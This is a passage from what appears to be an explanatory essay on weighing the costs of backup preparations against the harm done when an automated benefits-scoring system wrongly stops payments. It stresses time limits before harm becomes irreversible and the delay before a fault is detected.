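The second option is clearly worth paying for. The third costs another £400,000 a year and prevents only £12,000 of harm, because caseworkers can already restore payments by hand while they wait for a proper repair. A second supplier or a simpler in-house system might be worth its cost for a bank that screens millions of card payments a day, since people could not take over that work.

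The formula treats every day of harm as equally bad, which is often wrong. A claimant may borrow from her sister for the first two weeks, but after two months she could face eviction, and a later repayment won't give her the flat back. The institution should therefore first set a limit on T that falls before the harm becomes hard to reverse. If the agency sets that limit at 30 days, waiting 90 days for the supplier is unacceptable even if every alternative costs more. If it can't afford any preparation that meets the limit, it should not use the score to stop anyone's payments.

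T also includes the time it takes to notice the fault. An agency that can restore payments in a day but takes a year to discover that they stopped has a T of 366 days, and a second supplier would not reduce it. That agency should spend its money first on reading logs and checking a sample of decisions. The supplier's promised repair time is a poor estimate of the rest of T, because it leaves out the days that staff spend finding the right records and agreeing on who may override the system. The agency can measure those days in a drill.
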